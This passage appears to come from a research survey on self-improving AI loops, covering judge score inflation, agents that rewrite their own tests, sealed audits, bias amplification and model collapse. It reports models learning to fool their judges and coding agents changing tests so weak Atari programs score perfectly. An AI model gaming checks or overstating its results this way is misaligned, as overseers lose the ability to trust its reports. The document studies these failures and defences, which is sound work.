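The acceptance rates from the table of checkers in the previous section show how large such a discrepancy can get. If $p$ is again the model's accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, the judge's pass rate is $pa+(1-p)b$. Subtracting the true accuracy $p$ gives

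$$\text{pass rate}-p=(1-p)\,b-p\,(1-a)\;\le\;1-p$$

The inequality holds because $b$ is at most 1 and the term $p(1-a)$ is never negative. A judge can overstate a model's accuracy only on the answers that are wrong, so the overstatement cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. This limit follows from simple arithmetic and applies to any judge. With an initial accuracy of 0.209, the limit is 0.791. Two short rounds of training brought the model close to it, with a measured gap of 0.735.

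#### How far the headline result extends

The headline case depends on Zhou having deliberately kept the model's accuracy low, to leave room for errors, by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring a rigid answer format. When the model could reason, it started at 83.6% correct on a related set of problems, and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

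At high accuracy, the gap can be small even if the judge is still bad at finding errors. In the run with reasoning switched on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were fewer wrong answers to accept. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that a model mostly fails, which are also the tasks where people most want a loop to help.

A second experiment shows that the handicap isn't necessary. A smaller model, with reasoning on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. Zhou did no training and only selected the program that the judge preferred. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 0.20 with one program per problem and by 0.588 with 16 to choose from, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

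The effect does not always appear. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

A control run suggests that the judge's verdicts were the cause. Zhou kept the same data and training method but rewarded answers that matched the true solution. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

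#### Other judges make the same mistakes

If the model had merely learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou gave the same answers to judges from other model families and to larger models of the same family:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
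| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Averaged over all three, the panel of judges in the last row went from accepting 44% of the wrong answers to 65%. Even in the mildest run, Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57% of the wrong answers on its own, and adding the other two judges lowered that by only two percentage points.

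Zhou explains this by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks more plausible, then so is any panel whose verdict moves toward acceptance as more members accept, such as one that uses a majority vote or a unanimity rule. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore helps them get past every such panel. The judges' mistakes did overlap, as all three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

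Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that got past all three judges from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by a larger judge that had played no part in training, from 56% to 85%. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that two weak checks together beat either one, because those checks were filtering answers that had not yet been optimized to pass them.

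#### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out each problem for itself and to reject an answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a subset of 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the model's answer, to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if they matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2%.

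Under the second procedure, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it independently makes the same mistake. If it solves a share $q$ of the problems that the model gets wrong, it accepts at most a share $1-q$ of the wrong answers. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so if it had worked independently, it would have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. Under the first instruction it accepted 71.9%, which shows that seeing the answer influenced its supposedly independent solution.

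The repair looks strong partly because the judge had an advantage that the model lacked. The model got 20% of the problems right with reasoning switched off, but the same model got 93% right when it solved them as a judge. In an ordinary loop, the model and judge may be about equally capable. If both solve 20%, the bound allows up to 80% false acceptances, although the judge's wrong answers will often differ from the model's. In the programming experiment, answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 0.378 to 0.227, but increased that of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, from 0.588 to 0.637. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out most essays, plans and designs.

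Zhou also used a stricter version of the procedure as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented a false improvement in the score, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

### When the agent writes its own tests

In Zhou's experiment the judge's instructions stayed the same, but many coding agents also rewrite the tests they have to pass. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* studies this with language models that write programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the agent saw the current program, tests and test results, and could rewrite both the program and the tests. A hidden evaluation then ran the program in a slightly changed version of the game, in which a button press might repeat by itself.

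OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score of 1.00 in all five games. The hidden results were very different:

| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's program, hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 |

Across seven models and five games, every final self-score was at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play, and six of them had the lowest possible score in Pong. Some agents never found a useful strategy and wrote tests that a useless one could pass. Others found a good strategy but later overwrote it and changed their tests to fit the new version. In one Breakout run, the hidden score went from 17.6 to 7.5, then to 18.1, then to 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%.

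#### Six rules for accepting a change

The researchers compared six acceptance rules on Breakout. The table gives each rule's mean hidden score over three runs, and the number after the ± sign is half the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Rule | How it works | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Every valid change enters | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 7.4 ± 3.9 |
| Monotone | The agent may only strengthen its tests | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |
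| Discriminative | The program must beat a trivial one on the agent's tests | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 5.4 ± 3.1 |
| Endogenous gate | The agent's tests decide, and a rejected change is undone | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |
| Sealed audit | Hidden games decide, and the agent learns only the verdict | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 15.2 ± 7.6 |
| Leaky audit | The same hidden games decide, but the agent sees the scores | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

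The sealed audit had the highest mean for all six models in this comparison, tied in one case with the leaky version. Rules that only made the agent's tests stricter helped little, because a harder test can still cover the wrong situations. Beating a trivial program is also easy for an agent that already has a much better one.

Each condition had only three runs, and the differences between runs were sometimes as large as the effect. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with the sealed audit (half-range 26.0) and 19.1 with no protection (half-range 17.9). The rules also used different numbers of proposals. In a smaller comparison that gave four models the same number of proposals under each rule, the average hidden scores were 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the endogenous gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. About four fifths of the benefit came from having a gate that could undo changes,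 even though it relied on the agent's own tests. The outside evidence added the rest, which is less than the main table suggests.

#### What evidence from inside the loop can decide

The same work gives a general limit on gates that use only what the agent can see. Suppose a gate accepts good changes at rate $a$ and harmful ones at rate $b$. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance between the evidence that good changes produce and the evidence that harmful ones produce. It is the largest difference in probability that the two cases can give to the same observable event. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if the evidence always separates them. "The gate accepts" is one such event, so $a-b$ cannot exceed $\mathrm{TV}$. In terms of the two kinds of error,

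$$(1-a)+b\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}$$

where $1-a$ is the rate of false rejections and $b$ the rate of false acceptances. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.1, a gate that accepts 90% of good changes must also accept at least 80% of harmful ones, however cleverly it weighs the evidence. The limit does not imply that an agent's own tests are always useless. If they fail more often on harmful changes, $\mathrm{TV}$ is larger and a gate can use the difference. An outside signal helps in the same way, and only to the extent that it tells good changes from harmful ones.

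The sealed audit, which its designers call SEAL, rests on four conditions:

- The system running the loop fixes the audit games, so the agent can't choose easy ones.
- The agent never sees the games or the scores, so it can't adapt to them.
- The agent receives a single bit of feedback, accept or reject, so the audit score doesn't become a new target.
- A change that does clearly worse than the current version never enters the next round.

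The last condition allows a margin, so if the current version scores $c$ on the audit, a candidate enters with any score of at least $c-\max(\delta,\rho|c|)$, where $\delta$ and $\rho$ are small constants. Because each candidate is always compared with the current version, several small losses within the margin could add up.

An audit that meets all four conditions still measures only a sample of the program's performance, so it can accept a change that makes the program worse. In a longer Breakout run, one accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final hidden evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected 19 more candidates, which prevented a collapse but also kept the harmful change in place.

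### Audits that share the judge's bias

Even a sealed audit needs a grader that is independent of the judge that guided the search. Chen and colleagues show how much of the judge's error gets through when the grader shares it. For a version $A$ with true performance $V(A)$, let $k(A)$ be the amount by which the development judge systematically overrates it, perhaps because its answers are long or sound confident. The two scores are then

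$$\text{development score}=V(A)+k(A)+\text{noise}$$
$$\text{audit score}=V(A)+\lambda\,k(A)+\text{noise}$$

The number $\lambda$ describes how far the audit's grader shares the judge's bias. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the same judge does both jobs in the same way. If the noise averages zero, subtracting the first version's audit score from the last version's gives

$$\text{expected audited gain}-\text{expected true gain}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(\text{last})-k(\text{first})\big]$$

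Suppose a judge overrates the first version by 2 points and the last version by 12, because the loop has selected for features that the judge scores highly. With $\lambda=0.5$, the audit overstates the gain by 5 points. Doubling the number of audit tasks reduces the noise but not this 5-point error. A constant bias would cancel out of the comparison, but a loop that selects on the development score selects for $k$ as well as $V$, so $k$ tends to grow.

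This simple model assumes that both scores use the same scale and that the shared bias combines linearly. Its main lesson does not depend on those assumptions, and Zhou's results illustrate it. Choosing a judge from another company did not bring $\lambda$ to zero, while the same AI model used under a different procedure shared far less of the bias. Estimating $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's preferences, such as a program that checks the property directly or a set of expert labels. The comparison should include outputs from late in the run, since a judge may agree with the experts on ordinary answers and fail on optimized ones.

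Chen and colleagues describe a system called MASS in which one model does the tasks, grades them and proposes the improvements. Two outside judges scored its results as gains, but one was the model that had written the practice tasks. The results were flat on two benchmarks with tests that a computer can run. Any two parts that learn together can come to share errors. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a model that sets problems and a model that solves them increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

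### When the evaluator changes

An evaluator can be worth replacing during a run because people find exploits in it or the system outgrows it. Pu and colleagues searched for better test suites, and those they found caught 59.9% of the revisions that changed a coding agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests. Keeping the weaker tests just to have an unbroken series of scores would be a poor choice.

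The drawback is that scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which graders became more permissive without any gain in ability.

When the scoring criteria change, rescoring old versions of the system under the new criteria makes their scores comparable with the latest ones. Suppose the score rose from 50 last week to 60 today, but last week's version scores 58 under the new criteria. Improvement in the system then accounts for only 2 of the 10 points, and the change in criteria accounts for the other 8. Rescoring is possible only if someone has kept the old versions in working order. It also doesn't show whether the new criteria are any good, because a lenient judge can inflate both versions' scores equally.

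*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a loop in which evaluators develop along with the agents they score. The evaluator may change only between stretches of the search called epochs, so all the candidates in one epoch face the same standard. This design let the loop work on scientific papers and mathematical proofs, which no fixed benchmark could score directly. According to Chen and colleagues, each new evaluator also had to pass a check against fixed human or objective labels. The outputs were not checked against such labels. The panel that graded the final proofs included the system's own grader. When that grader was excluded, the system lost its apparent advantage over a prover designed by people, scoring 4.03 to the prover's 4.08.

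Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 14 let the system change its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests. Eight of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes, so readers cannot tell whether the rising scores reflect real progress.

### Signs of divergence

The most direct sign that a development score has separated from the goal is that it rises while an outside measurement of the same versions does not. Chen and colleagues describe a loop for reading heart traces whose error rate on its feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. An operator has to measure both scores in the same rounds to see this, and only 10 of the 90 studies report doing so.

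Gains that come mostly from one kind of task, like the equation puzzles in the Amazon loop, are suspect. Researchers can easily copy the test used there, which is to reduce the weight of the improved category and see whether the outside result gets worse. If it doesn't, the category was probably not limiting the system.

An operator can estimate some of the risk before training. Zhou multiplies the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by the share of answers that are wrong. For Qwen3-4B this is about 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51. In that study, settings with a higher product had worse score inflation later, though the product doesn't predict how large the inflation will be. The rate of accepting wrong answers is worth measuring again during the run, on a fresh hand-graded sample. If it rises while the number of wrong answers stays about the same, the system is learning to convince the judge.

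An easy check is to reword the judge's instructions and grade the same outputs again. If the score changes a lot, it is a poor measure of those outputs. On one set of programs, a Llama judge understated the true pass rate by 0.106 under strict instructions and overstated it by 0.722 under lenient ones.

Perfect self-scores are another warning sign, especially on a task that the system found hard a few rounds earlier. A sudden change in style is also a warning sign. In the Gemma runs that went wrong, the share of answers cut off for excessive length rose from 14% to at least 40%. Normal length doesn't show that a run is sound, however, because the wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge became shorter on average.

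## Preventing bias from growing when a system learns from its own output

When a system trains on text it wrote, it also trains on its own habits, such as a phrase it often uses, a stereotype or a usual way of solving a problem. A habit can become more common from one round to the next if something in the training process favours it, which is called selection. Because each version learns from a limited sample, patterns can also become rarer or disappear by chance, which is called drift.

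Even a weak preference can have a large effect through selection. Suppose that half of a model's answers begin with a compliment, and that the judge choosing the training examples slightly favours those answers. In each round it multiplies their odds (the number of answers with a compliment divided by the number without) by 1.2. If every new version reproduces the chosen examples faithfully, a starting share $s_0$ becomes, after $n$ rounds,

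$$s_n=\frac{1.2^{\,n}s_0}{1-s_0+1.2^{\,n}s_0}$$

The share goes from 50% to 55% in the first round, which is easy to overlook, and reaches 86% after ten rounds.

Random drift can change a model's output even when nothing in the training process favors one pattern over another. If a pattern makes up 0.1% of a model's output and the next version trains on 1,000 samples, the pattern is missing from the training set with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. A model that learned only from those samples could not recover it. If this process repeats for ten rounds, the pattern disappears about 84% of the time.

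With 100,000 samples per round, the same pattern would almost never disappear. Larger samples protect against drift, but they don't correct the judge's bias toward compliments. Rerunning the loop with different random seeds helps distinguish the two mechanisms, because selection increases the same habit in every run, while drift removes different rare patterns in different runs.

### Models that favour their own text

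A model's preference for its own writing often affects which outputs are selected. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this preference in six models that repeatedly revised their own work. One task was translating into English from languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. In each round, the model marked the errors in its translation, deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one, with a minimum score of −25. It then rewrote the translation and kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score.

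The researchers defined self-bias as the average amount by which the model's score exceeded the true score. For three of the models, a graduate student graded 50 translations from the start and 50 from the tenth round:

| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, although they scored as more fluent on an automatic measure. Chen and colleagues describe a similar result in a study of literary translation, where revision pulled drafts toward the reviser's usual style instead of fixing their problems.

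Selecting among more candidates also increased self-bias. The self-bias of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was 8.75 when it scored a single translation and 20.9 when it picked the best of 32. Part of that increase is the usual effect of selecting on an inaccurate score. Xu and colleagues found better evidence of a preference for style when they asked three models to paraphrase translations that a different system had written. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models' scores did not reflect the drop in quality, and their self-bias rose.

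With outside feedback, self-bias fell and the translations improved from round to round. A separate program compared each translation with a correct one and gave the model only the location, type and severity of each error. The model's weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so the bias did not carry over to other texts. It would persist if a developer trained the next version on translations the model had chosen.

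### Why repeated learning can exaggerate a preference

Researchers who study human culture model this kind of chain as iterated learning, in which each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this model to language models.

In their version, every learner starts with the same prior $P_0(h)$, which gives the probability of each possible rule $h$ before the learner has seen any examples. After seeing the previous learner's examples $d_{t-1}$, it chooses the most probable rule that the loop's filter allows:

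$$h_t=\arg\max_{h\in H_{\text{eff}}}\;p(d_{t-1}\mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

$H_{\text{eff}}$ is the set of allowed rules. Ren and colleagues proved that after enough generations the chain of learners settles on an allowed rule at a peak of the prior. The original examples then no longer matter, because each learner has added the same prior preference to the evidence it inherited.

Whether bias grows depends partly on how each learner chooses a rule. Griffiths and Kalish showed in 2007 that if each learner in a chain learns from the previous one's output and draws a rule at random, in proportion to its probability, the chain ends up reproducing the learners' prior. A 60% preference for one style then stays at 60%, whereas it can grow to 100% if each learner chooses the most probable rule. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that how much bias grows is closely linked to whether a model's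 outputs behave like samples from its training data. If 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women, a model that labels every nurse a woman raises that share to 100%, while one that samples its labels keeps it near 80%.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory by asking a model to invent acronyms, giving it its own previous examples each time. Language models tend to favour common words. When 8 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, 97.5% of the final ones were. With a filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms, that share was 34%. The filter reduced the preference but did not remove it, as the share of common words still rose by 5 to 15 percentage points in three of the other four starting mixtures.

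The theory also explains why amplification can be useful. If the prior slightly favours a correct rule over an incorrect one, repeated learning makes the correct rule dominate. But the same process can also eliminate a second good rule that started out only slightly less likely than the first.

### When bias does and does not grow

The broadest test so far found amplification only occasionally, although Ren and colleagues call it inevitable for as long as a model keeps learning from its own samples. In that test, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. They trained an initial model on examples of the trait, had it write new text, and trained a fresh copy of the initial model on that text. They repeated this for several cycles and had another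 model rate the strength of the trait out of 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait rose at least 15 points above its starting strength in the fourth cycle or later.

Among 270 runs in which the models wrote documents, 12 met that standard. In the others, the trait held steady, faded or grew by less. Amplification was also rare when the models answered questions, and small changes to the setup could eliminate it. Belief in luck grew when the researchers started with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When they reran the 24-example case ten times with new random seeds, the growth never recurred. For sycophancy, it recurred in five of ten reruns. Many of the runs with amplification used only about 30 new texts per cycle, while one trait held steady with 250 or 1,000. This pattern is consistent with drift causing most of the increases.

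Direct preference optimization (DPO) did amplify traits across a wide range of settings. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Roe and colleagues always marked the newest model's answer as preferred over the initial model's, and they started each cycle from the previous cycle's weights. The judge still rated most of the amplified text as coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. Restarting from the initial model in each cycle removed most of the amplification.

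The exception matters because many self-improvement loops also continue from the latest version and reward what a judge or a user prefers. In a more realistic DPO experiment, Ren and colleagues had another model rank answers by helpfulness. The answers became more helpful but kept getting longer. Instructing the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length while reducing helpfulness only slightly, but an instruction that was too strong made the answers less helpful. This remedy requires someone to know which preference to correct.

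Most of Roe and colleagues' runs may disagree with the theory less than they seem to. Iterated learning strengthens preferences that the starting model already has. Roe and colleagues implanted new traits and returned to a model without them in every cycle, so under the theory, the traits should fade.

#### A stereotype that was already there

A fairer test of the theory would use a bias from the model's original training. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) did this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using gender stereotypes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They trained it on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions and then, for five rounds, on biographies that it generated. To generate them, the model either continued real biographies from their opening words or wrote new ones after seeing three examples. They tested it on real biographies by asking it to choose between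 two related professions, such as nurse and physician. Their gender gap measures how much more reliably the model recognises a profession for one gender than for the other.

| Training | Gap before generated data | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last version, real openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continue from the last version, new biographies | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
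| Restart each round, real openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restart each round, new biographies | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in all four settings, although in one it later returned almost to its starting value. With real openings and continued training, the model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, in line with existing stereotypes. Restarting did not prevent this, which fits the theory, because the restarted model began with the same stereotypes. Generated data may not explain the whole increase, because the initial training on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2.

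Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before a model's general abilities do. The first round of the run in the table's top row supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. But by round five that score had fallen from 42% to 32%, and in the second row it had fallen to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text well, kept improving. However, the researchers calculated it on each round's training data, and a model's generated text may simply be easier to predict.

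*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2's political bias grew over repeated cycles of training on its own output, even when they controlled for general deterioration. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is unclear how strongly current models would show the effect.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues named the general deterioration model collapse and described it in *Nature* in 2024. When each model trains on the output of the one before, rare events disappear first. The remaining output becomes more uniform until it barely resembles the original data. This happens partly because of drift and partly because each model learns imperfectly and passes its mistakes on.

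Groups that are rare in the data can also disappear from a model's output. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on images from the previous one, along with classifiers that each learned from the previous classifier's labels. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the share of generated images showing the disadvantaged gender group eventually fell to zero. The direction of collapse was hard to predict. A chain trained on coloured handwritten digits converged on shapes resembling an 8, and on CelebA the label that came to dominate was the one less common in the original data.

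#### Replacing real data or adding to it

A simple case shows how much it matters whether the real data stays in the training set. Suppose each model estimates a single number by averaging its training data. The first batch is real, and each later batch consists of the latest estimate plus random noise. Let $w_n$ be the estimate after $n$ batches and $e_n$ the average noise in batch $n$, which has variance $v$.

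If each batch replaces the last, then $w_n=w_{n-1}+e_n$. Every round adds the full error of a new batch. If each batch joins all the earlier ones, it makes up only $1/n$ of the data, and the algebra gives $w_n=w_{n-1}+e_n/n$. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{replacing: } n\,v\qquad\qquad\text{accumulating: } v\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v$$

The same two results hold for linear regression with many variables, where $v$ becomes the error of a model trained on the first, real batch. Replacing the data makes the error 100 times as large after 100 rounds, while accumulating it keeps the error below 1.65 times the original, however many rounds are run. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound for accumulation and reports that collapse no longer occurred in experiments when generated data accumulated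 alongside real data.

Accumulation better describes how developers collect text for initial training, since generated pages join the human writing already on the web. A self-improvement loop that trains each version only on the latest outputs is closer to replacement. For example, Proskurina and colleagues discarded each round's biographies after use. A developer can choose accumulation by keeping the old data, but the training set then grows every round. If the developer trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection to save money, the bound above no longer applies directly.

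The bound also assumes that the errors average zero, so it covers drift and not selection. The earlier example of compliments shows the difference. Suppose that half of the human-written answers contain a compliment, and that the judge still multiplies the odds by 1.2 when it filters generated answers:

| Training data in each round | Share with compliments after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
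| Only the latest generated answers | 86% | 100% |
| All earlier data plus an equal-sized batch of new answers | 59% | Rises ever more slowly toward 100% |
| 10% human answers, 90% generated | 73% | 77% |
| 50% human answers, 50% generated | 54% | 54% |

Accumulating data slows selection but doesn't stop it, because the human share of the data keeps shrinking. After 100 rounds the figure would be about 68%. A fixed share of human data sets a permanent limit, but the limit is loose if the share is small. Human data also has its own biases, which none of these settings would reduce.

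### Fewer ways to find an answer

A system can become more accurate on its first attempt while losing solutions that it used to find occasionally. If it solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, its coverage with $k$ attempts is the average over all problems of

$$1-(1-p_i)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 20% to 30%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 20 attempts has fallen from 99% to 50%.

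Yue and colleagues reported this pattern. It is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' view that longer training adds new abilities, because a model can gain some solutions while losing others, and a single average can hide both changes.

Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts, determines which correct answers later rounds of self-improvement can select from. Coverage can shrink even when the answer checker is perfect. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, it has a 92% chance of producing no correct answer. A training set made only of correct answers then contains no examples of that problem, but many examples of easy ones.

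Language can lose structure as well as variety when models learn from generated text. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 50,000 generated passages in each of ten generations. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. They also measured how consistently the passages expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. That score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so measurements from only the first three generations would have shown an improvement.

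Every generation in that experiment started from the same original model, so the decline was passed on through the training data rather than through accumulated changes in the weights. The sampling method probably contributed, because it excluded the least likely 5% of continuations at each step. This biases the output against rare forms, and a larger sample would not correct the bias.

### What each remedy stops

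| Remedy | Effect on selection | Effect on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Retained real data | Slows it, or limits it if the real share is fixed | Limits the error and keeps the rare patterns in that data |
| Outside verification of generated data | Stops errors that the check detects, but not preferences among answers that pass | Cannot restore what is missing |
| Diversity quotas | Hold the listed categories near a chosen share | Keep those categories if the system still produces them |
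| Checks by subgroup | Reveal it in the groups measured | Reveal losses in the groups measured |
| Restarting from the original model | Removes changes built up in the weights, but not the original model's biases | Does not stop losses that pass through the data |

Real data also slowed the decline in Wyllie and colleagues' chains. Classifiers trained on an even mixture of real and generated images performed much better than those trained on generated images alone. The mixture did not make the classifiers fair, partly because the researchers let each classifier's mistakes change who appeared in the real data, as happens when people stop using a service that works badly for them.

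Outside verification works when it tests qualities that matter. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score the generated passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent and whether a summary kept their meaning. Training on the highest-scoring 70% preserved the link between meaning and structure, but training on a random 70% did not. A filter that selects for plausible writing may do harm, since model judges can accept convincing errors.

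A filter also does not remove a preference among the answers it accepts. Ren and colleagues gave models eight examples of which objects switch on a light and asked for the underlying rule. Several rules fitted all the examples, and the researchers had planted a preference for those in which one particular object, a screen, had no effect. For a version of GPT-3.5, checking each rule with a program raised the average number of examples that the final rule explained from 5.6 to 7.4. But the share of final rules with the planted preference also rose, from 80% to 100%, and the check did not reduce it in any of the four models tested. This preference was harmless, but a stereotype compatible with every correct answer would also pass such a check.

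Quotas directly change what enters the training set. Wyllie and colleagues drew about 25% more images than they needed for each training batch, sorted them by label and group, and filled an equal quota for every combination as far as they could. This made the classifiers fairer on most of the datasets. It failed for classifiers trained on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, because the generator produced too few usable images of people from six of the seven racial groups. Quotas also require someone to decide in advance which categories matter, and they do not correct wrong labels. Filling a quota may mean reusing the same few images, along with any mistakes in them.

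Subgroups need separate checks because an average can hide a serious loss in one of them. If a group accounts for 2% of the test tasks and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, the overall score drops by only 0.6 points. General measures of variety can also miss growing bias. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, the vocabulary of the generated biographies changed little while the gender gap grew. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, the text at first became less predictable as the trait strengthened. Safety behaviour also needs its own checks, because further training can weaken it without lowering task scores.

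Checking a model's results for each subgroup prevents harm only if a bad result stops the model from being promoted. The check also needs a fixed standard from outside the loop. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and measured unfairness was close to zero. But when they used the original labels, accuracy for the two sets of coloured digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps between groups widened.

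## Accepting changes when scores are noisy

A self-improvement loop can promote several changes and report a large gain even if none of its proposals is better than the starting version. Chen and colleagues, who examined 90 self-improvement studies, calculate what to expect in that case. Suppose a loop scores its starting version and 99 proposals on a fixed set of tasks, and promotes any proposal that outscores the current version. All 100 versions are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent chance errors.

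The second version scored has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of promotions is therefore

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2$$

The loop ends with whichever version got the highest of the 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.51 standard errors too high. On 500 pass/fail tasks with a true success rate of 50%, one standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the loop reports a gain of about 5.6 points entirely by chance. With 1,000 proposals, it would make about 6.5 promotions and report a gain of about 7.2 points. The highest of several noisy scores is usually due partly to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

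Real loops differ from this model, mainly because successive versions give the same answer on most tasks, so their scores share most of the same chance error. If two versions disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 points if their errors were independent. The 5.6 points are therefore a reference figure, not a prediction. An operator can measure the figure for a particular loop by running it with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and recording how much the score still rises.

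### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues distinguish three ways chance can lead to false promotions. A loop may pick the best of several candidates in a round, which favours candidates with lucky scores. It may run many tests, which makes at least one false promotion more likely. It may also use results from a test set to design new candidates, then test them on the same set.

| Source of error | Does fresh test data each round cure it? | Does a stricter threshold for each test cure it? |
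|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several candidates | No | Yes |
| Testing in many rounds | No | Yes |
| Adapting to a reused test set | Yes | Not if it counts only the tests actually run |

The usual way to set a stricter threshold is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A loop that tests 8 candidates in each of 200 rounds runs 1,600 tests. At a 5% error rate per test, an average of up to 80 worthless candidates would pass. If the error rate per test is instead 5% divided by 1,600, the chance that any worthless candidate passes is at most 5%.

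That calculation assumes that nobody used the test set to design the candidates. Suppose an improver tries 50 small changes that neither help nor harm, and sees their scores. By luck, about 25 of them score better than the current version, by 0.8 standard errors on average. The improver combines those 25 into one candidate. If the effects are independent and add up, the combination scores $25\times0.8/\sqrt{25}=4$ standard errors better. In an ordinary test, a result that extreme would occur by chance about once in 32,000 tries. Correcting for the 51 tests only requires a result that would occur about once in 1,000 tries, so the combination passes easily, even though it would have no advantage on new tasks.

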